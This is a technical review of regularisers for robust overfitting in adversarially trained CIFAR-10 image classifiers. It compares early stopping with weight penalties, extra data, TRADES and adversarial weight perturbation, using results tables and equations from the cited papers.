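# Regularisers for robust overfitting: can flatness penalties, low-curvature activations, extra data or weight averaging beat early stopping?

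## Adversarial training, robust overfitting and what it means to beat early stopping

Adversarial training teaches image classifiers to withstand adversarial examples, which are images that someone has slightly and deliberately altered to make the classifier mislabel them. The alterations are usually too small for a person to notice. During training, an attack alters each image to raise the network's loss, and the network learns from the altered image instead of the original. If training runs long enough, however, accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then declines, even as accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. This decline is called robust overfitting.

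The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the network from near the point in training when its robust accuracy on held-out data peaked. A regulariser is any change to training that discourages a network from fitting its training set too closely. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that none of the regularisers they tried beat early stopping alone. Researchers have since proposed many methods meant to beat it, but whether they do depends largely on how success is defined.

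Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. The attacker may change each colour value by at most 8/255, or eight steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. This limit is called the ℓ∞ radius because the ℓ∞ norm of an alteration is its largest change to any single value. Figures refer to this setting unless labelled otherwise. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under a named attack, and standard accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when they are unaltered.

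### The objective and the attacks

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that nearly all later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image drawn from the distribution 𝒟, y for its correct label, δ for the alteration and ε for the radius. L is the loss, normally cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the permitted alteration of x that most increases the loss. The trainer solves the outer minimisation by finding weights that keep the average loss low even under these alterations. In practice the trainer averages over a finite training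 set instead of the whole distribution, so the network can overfit, and a low adversarial loss on 50,000 training images doesn't guarantee a low loss on new ones.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training relies on an approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta^{(k)},\, y)\big)\Big)$$

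The counter k numbers the steps. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which a small change to the colour values raises the loss fastest. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, so each step moves every value by the same amount, the step size α. The projection Π then clips any value that has moved more than ε from the original. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the permitted box. PGD-20 takes 20 steps, while training commonly uses ten steps with α = 2/255. A single step of size ε gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs much less computation but is a much weaker attack.

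To test how well PGD approximates the worst-case loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images. The final losses clustered tightly, although the alterations lay far apart. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do significantly better. The conjecture has held up well enough for training but not for testing, as discussed below.

A popular variant is TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived by splitting robust error into two parts. One is ordinary error on unaltered images. The other, boundary error, counts images that the network gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. TRADES penalises both:

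$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, f_\theta(x)\big)\Big]$$

f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far the attack shifts them. A larger β increases robustness but lowers standard accuracy. The second term contains no label, so it also works on unlabelled images.

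As of 2026, the standard test of adversarial robustness is still AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) built from four attacks in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss based on differences between class scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, and the user has nothing to tune.

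### What robust overfitting looks like

A typical run lasts 200 epochs, or passes through the training set. The learning rate, which scales each update to the weights, starts at 0.1 and drops tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Robust accuracy rises slowly on both training and test images until the first learning rate drop. Robust test accuracy jumps right after that drop, then steadily falls while robust training accuracy climbs. The robust generalisation gap, which is robust training accuracy minus robust test accuracy, is large by the end of training.

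Rice and colleagues (2020) measured a fall of about eight points in robust test accuracy from peak to end of training, using a wide residual network under PGD-10. More recent papers report the same pattern. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) trained a PreActResNet-18 (a small residual network common in this work), whose robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 108 of 200 and then declined. They found the effect much milder at a perturbation radius of 2/255. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports the same late decline in several runs with Muon, a newer optimiser that orthogonalises its weight updates, and recommends early stopping on robust validation accuracy.

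Robust overfitting is different from catastrophic overfitting, a failure that Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named in *Fast is better than free*. They showed that single-step FGSM training can produce networks about as robust as PGD training does, with less compute, if the attack starts from a random point. But with a poor choice of starting point or step size, robust accuracy under PGD drops abruptly to 0%, even on the training images.

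*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements so far. In plain FGSM training of a ResNet-18, PGD-10 accuracy on validation images fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, while the network still classified FGSM-altered images correctly. Pan repeated the run, saving the weights every 25 batches, and found that the collapse took only about 75 batches. Standard accuracy rose during the collapse, so the usual training logs showed no sign of it.

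Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, traced the failure to "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which are a few large weights in the early layers that defeat the single-step attack without making the network robust to other attacks. At a radius of 16/255, removing the largest 10% of the weights in those layers cut accuracy under FGSM by 22 points and raised accuracy under PGD, but only to 2.65%.

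Catastrophic overfitting is overfitting to a weak attack, while robust overfitting is overfitting to the training images. Running a strong attack on the training set distinguishes them. After catastrophic overfitting, the network fails against the strong attack even on training images. During robust overfitting, its accuracy against that attack keeps improving on training images, and the problem appears only on test images. Preventing one does not prevent the other. Rice and colleagues prevented the sudden collapse of catastrophic overfitting by reducing the FGSM step size to 7/255, but still saw the slow decline of robust overfitting.

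### Three results that papers run together

Papers in this area say that a method "mitigates robust overfitting" when they have shown any of the following:

- a smaller robust generalisation gap;
- a last checkpoint (the network at the end of training) about as robust as the best one (its peak during training);
- a checkpoint more robust than the early-stopped baseline, meaning plain adversarial training with its checkpoint chosen on held-out data.

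To beat early stopping on robustness, a method must produce a more robust checkpoint than the one early stopping selects. Preventing the late decline in robustness is not enough, because early stopping already avoids it by keeping a checkpoint from before the decline.

It is surprisingly easy to get a small gap and a steady last checkpoint without any gain at all. By definition, robust test accuracy equals robust training accuracy minus the gap. A method can therefore shrink the gap by lowering the training figure, which takes no skill. Suppose someone adds such a heavy penalty on the size of the weights that the network can no longer fit its training images closely. The numbers here are invented:

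| Network | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training, last checkpoint | 88% | 45% | 43 points |
| Plain adversarial training, early-stopped | 62% | 52% | 10 points |
| Heavy penalty, best checkpoint | 50% | 48% | 2 points |
| Heavy penalty, last checkpoint | 50% | 48% | 2 points |

The penalty nearly closes the gap, and the last checkpoint of the network trained with it is as good as the best. That checkpoint appears to gain three points over the last checkpoint of plain training, but it is four points worse than the early-stopped network.

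A method can reduce robust overfitting without beating early stopping. When Rice and colleagues made explicit penalties on the weights strong enough, the training and test curves coincided, but the networks ended up less robust. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that BETA-AT, which gives the attacker and the network separate objectives, performs similarly at its last and best checkpoints. It clearly outperforms plain adversarial training and TRADES when last checkpoints are compared, but is only comparable to them when every method uses early stopping.

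A steady last checkpoint has some practical value. *Don't stop me now* (2026) distinguishes two procedures called "early stopping": halting a run once the validation score has stopped improving, and finishing the run, then going back to the checkpoint with the best validation score. Comparisons of regularisers mostly use the second, which saves no computing time and requires setting aside data and attacking it regularly throughout training. A method whose accuracy never declines makes this unnecessary, and papers should report that as a convenience.

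A method also improves on early stopping if it matches the early-stopped baseline's robust accuracy and has higher standard accuracy, say by three percentage points. Raising one kind of accuracy usually lowers the other. When Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES for 100 epochs, with a radius of 0.031 (almost exactly 8/255), raising β from 1 to 5 lifted robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 44.68% to 50.64% and lowered standard accuracy from 87.01% to 81.72%. Small robust gains therefore call for caution. A method that adds one point of robust accuracy and loses five of standard accuracy may only have made a trade-off that the baseline could have made just as well by changing β.

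### Choosing the checkpoint and the attack

Early stopping needs a rule for picking the checkpoint, and picking the one with the highest test-set score is unsound because that score tends to overstate how well the network would do on new images. A run has about 200 checkpoints, and each one's test score is partly luck, so the highest is likely to be a lucky one. This bias is larger for a method whose accuracy fluctuates from epoch to epoch than for one with a smooth curve.

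The remedy is to hold out some training images, attack them at each epoch, choose the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on them, and use the test set only to evaluate that checkpoint. With 1,000 held-out images, Rice and colleagues lost just 0.2 points of robust accuracy compared with choosing on the test set. But near 50% accuracy, the standard error from sampling is about 1.6 points for 1,000 images, against 0.5 for the full 10,000 test images. So 1,000 images are enough to locate the peak roughly, but not to rank two checkpoints with similar accuracy reliably.

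The attack used to choose a checkpoint can take less compute than the one used for the final evaluation. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) chose checkpoints using PGD-40 on 1,024 validation images, then reported results from a much stronger set of attacks on the full test set. More recent work does the same. For example, *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) uses PGD for early stopping and AutoAttack for the final evaluation.

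The final attack has to be strong because any attack can only overstate robustness. An image that survives PGD-20 may have a harmful alteration nearby that PGD-20 did not find. The problem is worse because the overstatement differs between networks. When a network gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero, leaving PGD without a useful direction to search. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant produces this effect without changing any of its decisions. Croce and Hein showed the reverse by dividing a published defence's scores by a constant, after which PGD, previously nearly useless against it, began to work. Researchers call this kind of false robustness gradient masking. A regulariser that changes the scale of the scores, or the shape of the loss around each image, can cause some gradient masking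 by accident.

The errors are large enough to reverse rankings. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. For 13 models, the difference was more than ten points. Under their improved PGD with cross-entropy alone, a model by Pang and colleagues scored 57.07% and one by Engstrom and colleagues scored 51.72%. Under the full AutoAttack, the first fell to 43.48% and the second to 49.25%.

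Gowal and colleagues met the same problem with MART, a relative of TRADES that weights misclassified images differently. One very large network trained with MART on additional unlabelled images scored 71.08% under PGD-20 but 60.63% under their stronger attacks. In Pan's collapsed networks, robust accuracy rose to 86% when measured with three-step PGD, although ten steps were enough to defeat them. Even PGD-10 on held-out images is not fully reliable, since one of Pan's runs kept a high validation score under it after losing its robustness on the test set. Many gains in this literature are one or two points under PGD-20, which is well within what masking can produce.

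## The case for early stopping alone

Rice and colleagues found that extra unlabelled images were the only regulariser that clearly beat early stopping. They also claimed that plain adversarial training, stopped at its peak, matches newer training losses such as TRADES. But they tested this with a fairly weak attack, and later tests with stronger attacks put TRADES about a point ahead.

### How far robust accuracy falls

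Rice and colleagues looked for robust overfitting on four datasets: CIFAR-10; CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes; SVHN, which has photographs of house numbers; and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. On each dataset, they trained against an attacker with an ℓ∞ limit, which caps the change to each colour value, and against one with an ℓ2 limit, which caps the Euclidean length of the whole change.

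The table shows accuracy under PGD with ten steps (five or seven on ImageNet). "Best" is the highest robust accuracy any checkpoint reached on the test set, and "last" is the average over the final five epochs. The network was a WRN-28-10 (a wide residual network with 28 layers and a width factor of 10) for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a PreActResNet-18 for the rest.

| Dataset and radius | Robust, best | Robust, last | Fall | Standard, best | Standard, last |
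|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| SVHN, ℓ2 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% | 1.2 | 92.8% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 | 88.7% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 5.7 | 62.5% | 60.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 | 63.0% | 49.5% |
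| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 37.0% | 5.2% | 31.8 | 59.9% | 36.8% |

Robust accuracy fell in all eight cases. The ImageNet falls are the largest but also the weakest evidence, because Rice and colleagues started from robust networks that another group had already trained. The results also swung widely from epoch to epoch, and the paper gives three different values for the ℓ2 radius on ImageNet. The ℓ∞ network improved at first, from 33.6% to 37.3%, before it declined.

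The decline usually starts soon after the learning rate drops, so Rice and colleagues tried four gentler schedules on a PreActResNet-18: many small drops spread over 500 epochs, a linear decrease, a cosine curve, and a cyclic schedule that raises the rate and then lowers it. All four peaked below the standard schedule, and most peaked well before the end of the run. The cyclic schedule peaked near the end, but stretching it to 300 epochs made both its best and its last checkpoint worse.

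Tuning the standard schedule helped a little. Lowering the learning rate to 0.006 at epoch 100, instead of 0.01, raised the best checkpoint's accuracy under PGD-10 from 53.3% to 54.0%. Lowering it only to 0.05 reduced that accuracy to 50.7%. The networks still overfitted afterwards.

A short training run can avoid robust overfitting, but tuning its length is itself a form of early stopping. Single-step FGSM training with a 50-epoch cyclic schedule ended at 46.8% under PGD-10, close to the 46.3% peak of a 200-epoch run. Fewer epochs left the network undertrained, and more brought robust overfitting back.

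### Larger networks help, longer training doesn't

Experience with ordinary training suggests that overfitting should not be a serious problem. As networks grow, test error often falls, rises, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Very large networks can therefore fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data. Longer training also lets a network fit its data more closely, so one might expect it to reduce test error too.

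Rice and colleagues tested whether double descent explains robust overfitting by training 28-layer wide residual networks of many widths. Robust accuracy at the last checkpoint followed a double descent curve as width increased, and it kept improving beyond a width factor of 5. Increasing the width factor from 10 to 20 raised robust accuracy under PGD-10 from 56.8% to 58.2% at the best checkpoint and from 48.6% to 51.2% at the last. The widest network still lost seven points between its best and last checkpoints. Wider networks were more robust, but longer training reduced robustness at every width, so Rice and colleagues concluded that double descent and robust overfitting are separate phenomena.

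Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) disputed this in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* after training for much longer. With a WRN-28-5 and a fixed learning rate, robust test error rose as usual, then began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. A medium-sized network only overfitted, and a small one improved throughout. On this evidence, robust overfitting is the early part of a double descent over training time, and a 200-epoch run is too short to show the second descent.

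That is a fair correction to the theory, but it gives little practical reason to keep training. A run of 1,000 epochs takes five times as long as a normal one, and a fixed learning rate omits the sudden drop that produced the highest peaks in the schedule experiments. As a remedy, Dong and colleagues proposed better training labels rather than longer runs.

Mathematical results on simpler models also support stopping early. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) studies linear classifiers trained against an attacker on correctly labelled data. Training towards the largest possible margin on the attacked examples made the classifiers less robust on new data. Stopping earlier or penalising large weights avoided this. Robust overfitting can therefore occur without wrong labels, at least in linear models.

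Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, proved a related result for regression, where the network predicts a number instead of a class. They analysed an idealised, very wide network whose training is simple enough to describe exactly. Suppose that it learns from n noisy examples with d input values each, that the true function has smoothness s, and that an attacker can move a test input by a distance r. The smallest worst-case squared error that any method can guarantee is then, up to a constant factor,

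$$r^{2\min(1,s)} + n^{-\frac{2s}{2s+d}}$$

The first term is the unavoidable damage from the attacker, and the second shrinks as the number of examples grows. Hou and colleagues showed that the network achieves this rate if training stops at the right time. If training continues until the network fits the noisy examples exactly, its error under attack diverges. The theorem shows that fitting noise can destroy robustness. But their network trains on unaltered inputs, so the theorem doesn't explain why networks overfit when they train on attacked images.

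### The regularisers that Rice and colleagues tried

The main regulariser experiments used a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. ℓ1 regularisation penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, and ℓ2 penalises the sum of their squares. Cutout blanks out a square patch of each training image, while mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. The semi-supervised method adds 500,000 unlabelled images with pseudo-labels assigned by an ordinary trained classifier.

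Rice and colleagues tried a range of strengths for the penalties, for cutout and for mixup, and reported the best one for each. Robust accuracy is again measured under PGD-10. In the first row, "last" means the checkpoint they chose using 1,000 held-out images.

| Method | Robust, last | Robust, best | Fall | Standard, last | Standard, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping alone | 53.1% | 53.3% | 0.2 | 81.8% | 81.8% |
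| ℓ1 penalty | 47.0% | 51.4% | 4.4 | 84.1% | 84.6% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 44.8% | 53.6% | 8.8 | 84.3% | 85.1% |
| Cutout | 51.2% | 53.3% | 2.1 | 83.2% | 83.6% |
| Mixup | 50.9% | 53.7% | 2.8 | 76.7% | 81.0% |
| Semi-supervised data | 52.9% | 59.8% | 6.9 | 77.0% | 82.8% |

The paper's main table misprints the fall for ℓ2, which is 8.8 points by subtraction. The appendix gives the fall as 8.8 points but lists the last checkpoint at 48.6%, although only 44.8% is consistent with that fall. Both percentages are well below the result for early stopping.

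Among the methods without extra data, cutout and mixup came closest to replacing early stopping, but their last checkpoints were about two points less robust than the early-stopped network. Like the weight penalties, cutout was either too weak to stop the overfitting or so strong that it made the network less robust. Mixup prevented more of the decline, but its accuracy fluctuated more and its last checkpoint was no more robust than cutout's.

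Combining these methods with early stopping added almost nothing to robust accuracy. At their best checkpoints, ℓ2 and mixup beat early stopping alone by 0.3 and 0.4 points. Both differences are within sampling error, and the checkpoints were chosen on the test set.

The ℓ2 penalty looks better on standard accuracy. At its best checkpoint, the network scored 85.1% on unaltered images, against 81.8% for early stopping alone, with about the same robust accuracy. If that difference is real, combining early stopping with a stronger ℓ2 penalty than the weak one already in the baseline improves on early stopping alone. I would not put much weight on a single row with inconsistent figures, but the conclusion that nothing beat early stopping applies only to robust accuracy.

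### Why extra images were the exception

Semi-supervised data with early stopping reached 59.8%, against 53.3% for early stopping alone, probably because the network had new images to learn from. The other methods only change how it uses the same 50,000 images.

With the extra data, early stopping was mainly a way to avoid bad epochs rather than a steady decline. Robust test accuracy fluctuated over a range of almost ten points, even after training accuracy had levelled off, so it averaged only 52.9% over the last five epochs.

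Using the test set to pick the best epoch of such an erratic run probably inflates the result a little, but sampling error can't explain a lead of 6.5 points. Gowal and colleagues found a similar gain when they chose checkpoints on validation images. They used a WRN-28-10 and tested it with AutoAttack's two PGD attacks plus MultiTargeted, another strong attack. Adding 500,000 pseudo-labelled images raised the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training from 50.80% to 58.41%.

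### What early stopping costs

Standard accuracy often keeps rising after robust accuracy has peaked, so the most robust checkpoint is not the most accurate one on unaltered images. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes this as a drawback of early stopping, as do Dong and colleagues.

The amount of standard accuracy lost by stopping early varies a lot. In the WRN-28-10 run that Rice and colleagues reported, stopping at the peak lost only 0.5 points of standard accuracy and saved 8.2 points of robust accuracy. Dong and colleagues tested a PreActResNet-18 with AutoAttack. The best checkpoint had 47.35% robust and 82.67% standard accuracy, while the last had 41.42% and 84.91%, so stopping early lost 2.2 points of standard accuracy and saved 5.9 points of robust accuracy.

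Early stopping had a worse trade-off in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*. As a PreActResNet-18 continued training with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, its accuracy under APGD, an improved version of PGD, fell from 45.81% to 41.73%, while its standard accuracy rose from 78.60% to 82.37%. Early stopping therefore preserved 4.08 percentage points of robust accuracy but gave up 3.77 points of standard accuracy.

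On other datasets, early stopping may not reduce standard accuracy. Dong and colleagues found almost the same standard accuracy at the best and last checkpoints on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. When Rice and colleagues kept training their ImageNet networks, standard accuracy fell along with robust accuracy.

Early stopping also wastes training. With the usual schedule, robust accuracy peaks soon after epoch 100, so the chosen network gains nothing from almost half of the run, including the whole phase with the lowest learning rate. In ordinary training, those later epochs usually improve the network. A regulariser that let adversarially trained networks benefit from them too might reach a higher peak than early stopping can. The waste was smaller in Gowal and colleagues' set-up, where robust accuracy peaked shortly after the second learning rate drop, about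 75 minutes into a 90-minute run.

### Is early-stopped plain training as good as TRADES?

Rice and colleagues say in their abstract that early stopping can match the gains of "virtually all recent algorithmic improvements upon adversarial training". Their main test case was TRADES, whose inventors had reported 56.6% robust accuracy under a PGD-20 attack. With the same attack and type of network, Rice and colleagues reached 57.7% by using plain adversarial training and taking the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy.

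Rice and colleagues also found that the published TRADES result depended on early stopping. The released code lowers the learning rate at epoch 75 and ends training after epoch 76. When they let TRADES train to convergence, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% at the best checkpoint to 49.4%. Earlier comparisons had exaggerated the benefit of the TRADES loss because they compared an early-stopped TRADES network with plain networks that had already overfitted.

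Gowal and colleagues repeated the comparison later in 2020, with early stopping on validation images for both methods. The weaker attack in this table is PGD-40 on the difference between class scores, and the stronger one combines AutoAttack's PGD attacks with MultiTargeted. Both networks are WRN-28-10s.

| Training method | Standard | Weaker attack | Stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 84.85% | 53.87% | 50.80% |
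| TRADES | 82.74% | 53.85% | 51.91% |

Under PGD, the weaker attack, TRADES and plain training tie, much as Rice and colleagues found. Under the stronger attacks, TRADES leads by 1.1 points. Ten repeated runs of plain training varied by only about 0.23 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Plain training seems to have looked equal under PGD because PGD overstated its robustness more than that of TRADES.

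TRADES also had lower standard accuracy, by about two points, so its higher robust accuracy may only reflect a different trade-off between the two. Gowal and colleagues checked this by raising the radius in plain training to 9.6/255 while still testing at 8/255. Robust accuracy rose to 51.81%, almost level with TRADES, and standard accuracy was 83.60%, nearly a point higher than with TRADES. With the 500,000 extra images, the larger radius closed only about a third of the gap, with plain training reaching 58.77% and TRADES 59.45%.

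So the claim that early-stopped plain training equals TRADES is slightly wrong at the default settings. On CIFAR-10 alone, tuning one number in plain training removes nearly all of the difference.

### Early stopping in work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still rely on early stopping, but they now tend to apply it to every method they compare. The Muon paper, *Does simple trump complex?* and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* all do this. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) tests its own method, RPAT++, against the earlier ReBAT, using a PreActResNet-18 and AutoAttack. RPAT++ leads by 51.00% to 50.72% at the best checkpoint but by only 50.71% to 50.70% at the last.

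The choice of checkpoint can still change the size of a result considerably. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained student networks to match the predicted probabilities of an already robust teacher, comparing two teachers across five versions of this method. At the last checkpoint, one teacher's students averaged 54.97% accuracy under PGD-20 and the other's averaged 42.46%, a difference of 12.5 points.

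But the weaker students had fallen an average of 7.23 points from their peak, and the stronger ones only 0.53. If Lee and Chung measured these falls under the same attack, the two groups had peaked at about 49.7% and 55.5%. Early stopping would then remove more than half of the difference between the teachers, leaving a gap of almost six points.

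## The case for penalising sharp minima: adversarial weight perturbation

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) changes the training itself, whereas early stopping only decides which checkpoint to keep. At each update, AWP moves the network's weights slightly in the direction that most increases the adversarial loss, then updates them using the gradient at that point. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, tested it on a PreActResNet-18 against PGD-20 attacks. Robust accuracy peaked at 52.79% and ended at 44.44% with plain adversarial training, but peaked at 55.39% and ended at 54.73% with AWP. Even the last AWP checkpoint was therefore about two points better than the early-stopped baseline.

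### Why a flat minimum should generalise

The weight loss landscape is the adversarial loss on the training images as a function of the network's weights. A minimum is sharp if a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply, and flat if it barely raises it. New images produce a similar landscape, but its minima are in slightly different places. Weights at a training minimum are therefore slightly away from the matching test minimum, which raises the adversarial loss on new images much more when the minimum is sharp than when it is flat.

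Wu and colleagues looked for this pattern by moving a trained network's weights along random directions and computing the adversarial loss at each point. Earlier attempts had attacked the original network once and reused the altered images at every point. That underestimates the loss, because images made to attack one set of weights are less effective against another. Wu and colleagues instead ran a new PGD attack at each point. In a 200-epoch run, the loss landscape stayed flat until robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103, then sharpened as the robust generalisation gap widened. They found the same pattern with two larger networks, two other datasets, an ℓ2 attacker and two other learning rate schedules.

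A flat loss landscape doesn't guarantee high robust test accuracy, though. Of the five training methods compared, early stopping gave the flattest landscape and the smallest gap between training and test robust accuracy, but not the highest robust test accuracy. The early-stopped network reached only about 60% robust accuracy on its training images, 20 points less than at the end of the run. A flatness penalty can beat early stopping only if it keeps the gap small while the network keeps learning.

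### The objective and one update

Write ρ(w) for the average adversarial loss on the training images when the weights are w. AWP adds to this the largest rise in loss that a small shift v of the weights can cause:

$$\min_{w}\Big\{\rho(w) + \Big[\max_{v\in\mathcal{V}}\rho(w+v)-\rho(w)\Big]\Big\} \;=\; \min_{w}\max_{v\in\mathcal{V}}\rho(w+v)$$

The square bracket measures worst-case sharpness. The two copies of ρ(w) cancel, so the trainer simply minimises the loss at the worst nearby weights. No separate coefficient sets the strength of the penalty. It depends on the size of the permitted region 𝒱, which limits the shift in each layer l to a fixed fraction γ of that layer's weights:

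$$\|v_l\| \le \gamma\,\|w_l\|$$

The limit has to be relative because the scale of a layer's weights is partly arbitrary. In a network with ReLU activations, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. Under a fixed limit, this would make the first layer look flatter and the second sharper. A relative limit scales the permitted shifts with the weights. This is only a partial fix, because applying the same rescaling to a single unit within a layer can still change the measured sharpness.

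An invented network has one weight and two minima, one sharp and one flat. At distance u from the bottom, the loss is 0.10 + 50u² near the sharp minimum and 0.15 + 5u² near the flat one. Plain training favours the sharp minimum because 0.10 is lower. If the weight can shift by up to 0.05, the worst loss is 0.10 + 50 × 0.0025 = 0.225 at the sharp minimum and 0.15 + 5 × 0.0025 = 0.1625 at the flat one, so the AWP objective favours the flat one. With a radius below about 0.033, it favours the sharp one instead, so the result depends on γ.

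Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a real network. For each batch of images, AWP approximates it in three steps:

1. Run PGD on the images at the current weights w, normally for ten steps, to get altered images x′.
2. Compute the gradient g of the batch's loss on x′ with respect to the weights, and shift each layer uphill by the full permitted amount, v_l = γ‖w_l‖ g_l/‖g_l‖.
3. Compute the gradient again at the shifted weights w + v, then go back to w and take the ordinary training step with that second gradient.

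With learning rate η, the result is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla\rho_{\text{batch}}(w+v)$$

PGD alters each image separately, while the single shift v has to raise the loss on the whole batch.

The one-weight example shows how these steps drive a network out of a sharp valley. The weight starts at u = 0.01, and the learning rate is 0.01. In the sharp valley, plain gradient descent lands exactly on the minimum. AWP first moves the weight to 0.06, where the slope is 6, then applies that slope to the starting weight, which moves it to −0.05. From then on the weight jumps between −0.05 and 0.05. In the flat valley, AWP ends within 0.003 of the minimum.

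### Results on a small network

Wu and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 on three datasets for 200 epochs, with γ = 0.01. The table shows robust accuracy under PGD-20, averaged over five runs. The ℓ∞ radius is 8/255 and the ℓ2 radius 128/255.

| Dataset and attacker | Plain, best | Plain, last | AWP, best | AWP, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 52.79% | 44.44% | 55.39% | 54.73% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 27.22% | 20.82% | 30.71% | 30.28% |
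| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 53.36% | 44.49% | 59.12% | 55.87% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 69.15% | 65.93% | 72.69% | 72.08% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 41.33% | 35.27% | 45.60% | 44.66% |
| SVHN, ℓ2 | 66.87% | 65.03% | 72.57% | 67.73% |

In every row, the last checkpoint with AWP beats the best checkpoint without it. Lucky selection can't explain this result, because the comparison favours the network trained without AWP: Wu and colleagues used the test set to choose its best checkpoint, but made no such selection for AWP's last checkpoint.

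On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, AWP cut the late decline to less than one point. On SVHN, the network still lost 3.25 points after its peak under the ℓ∞ attacker and 4.84 under the ℓ2 attacker, where plain training lost 1.84. AWP raised the peak on SVHN by nearly six points, but it still needs early stopping there. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) likewise describes AWP as reducing robust overfitting but not preventing it, and points out that Wu and colleagues judged flatness only by eye.

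Wu and colleagues also retested the regularisers that Rice and colleagues had tried. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ attacker, the best checkpoints for ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties, cutout and mixup scored between 51.60% and 52.87%, so again none clearly beat plain training.

AWP appears to lower standard accuracy on CIFAR-10, which fell from 85.57% to 82.00% at the best checkpoint. However, the 85.57% figure is oddly high. Early-stopped networks of the same type scored around 82% in the experiments of Rice and colleagues and of Dong and colleagues, and compared with those networks, AWP loses almost no standard accuracy. Under the ℓ2 attacker, AWP raised standard accuracy on all three datasets.

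### Stronger attacks and wider networks

PGD-20 can overstate how much a regulariser improves robustness, so the AutoAttack results matter more. Wu and colleagues ran AutoAttack on wide residual networks, adding AWP with γ = 0.005 to five training methods. The first three used a WRN-34-10 and only the original images. The other two, pre-training and robust self-training (RST), used a WRN-28-10 and extra data. Pre-training starts from a network already trained on other images, and RST combines TRADES with 500,000 pseudo-labelled images.

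| Training method | AutoAttack, without AWP | AutoAttack, with AWP | Standard, without AWP | Standard, with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.60% | 54.04% | 86.07% | 85.57% |
| TRADES | 53.08% | 56.17% | 84.65% | 85.36% |
| MART | 51.10% | 54.23% | 84.17% | 84.43% |
| Pre-training | 54.92% | 57.39% | 87.89% | 88.33% |
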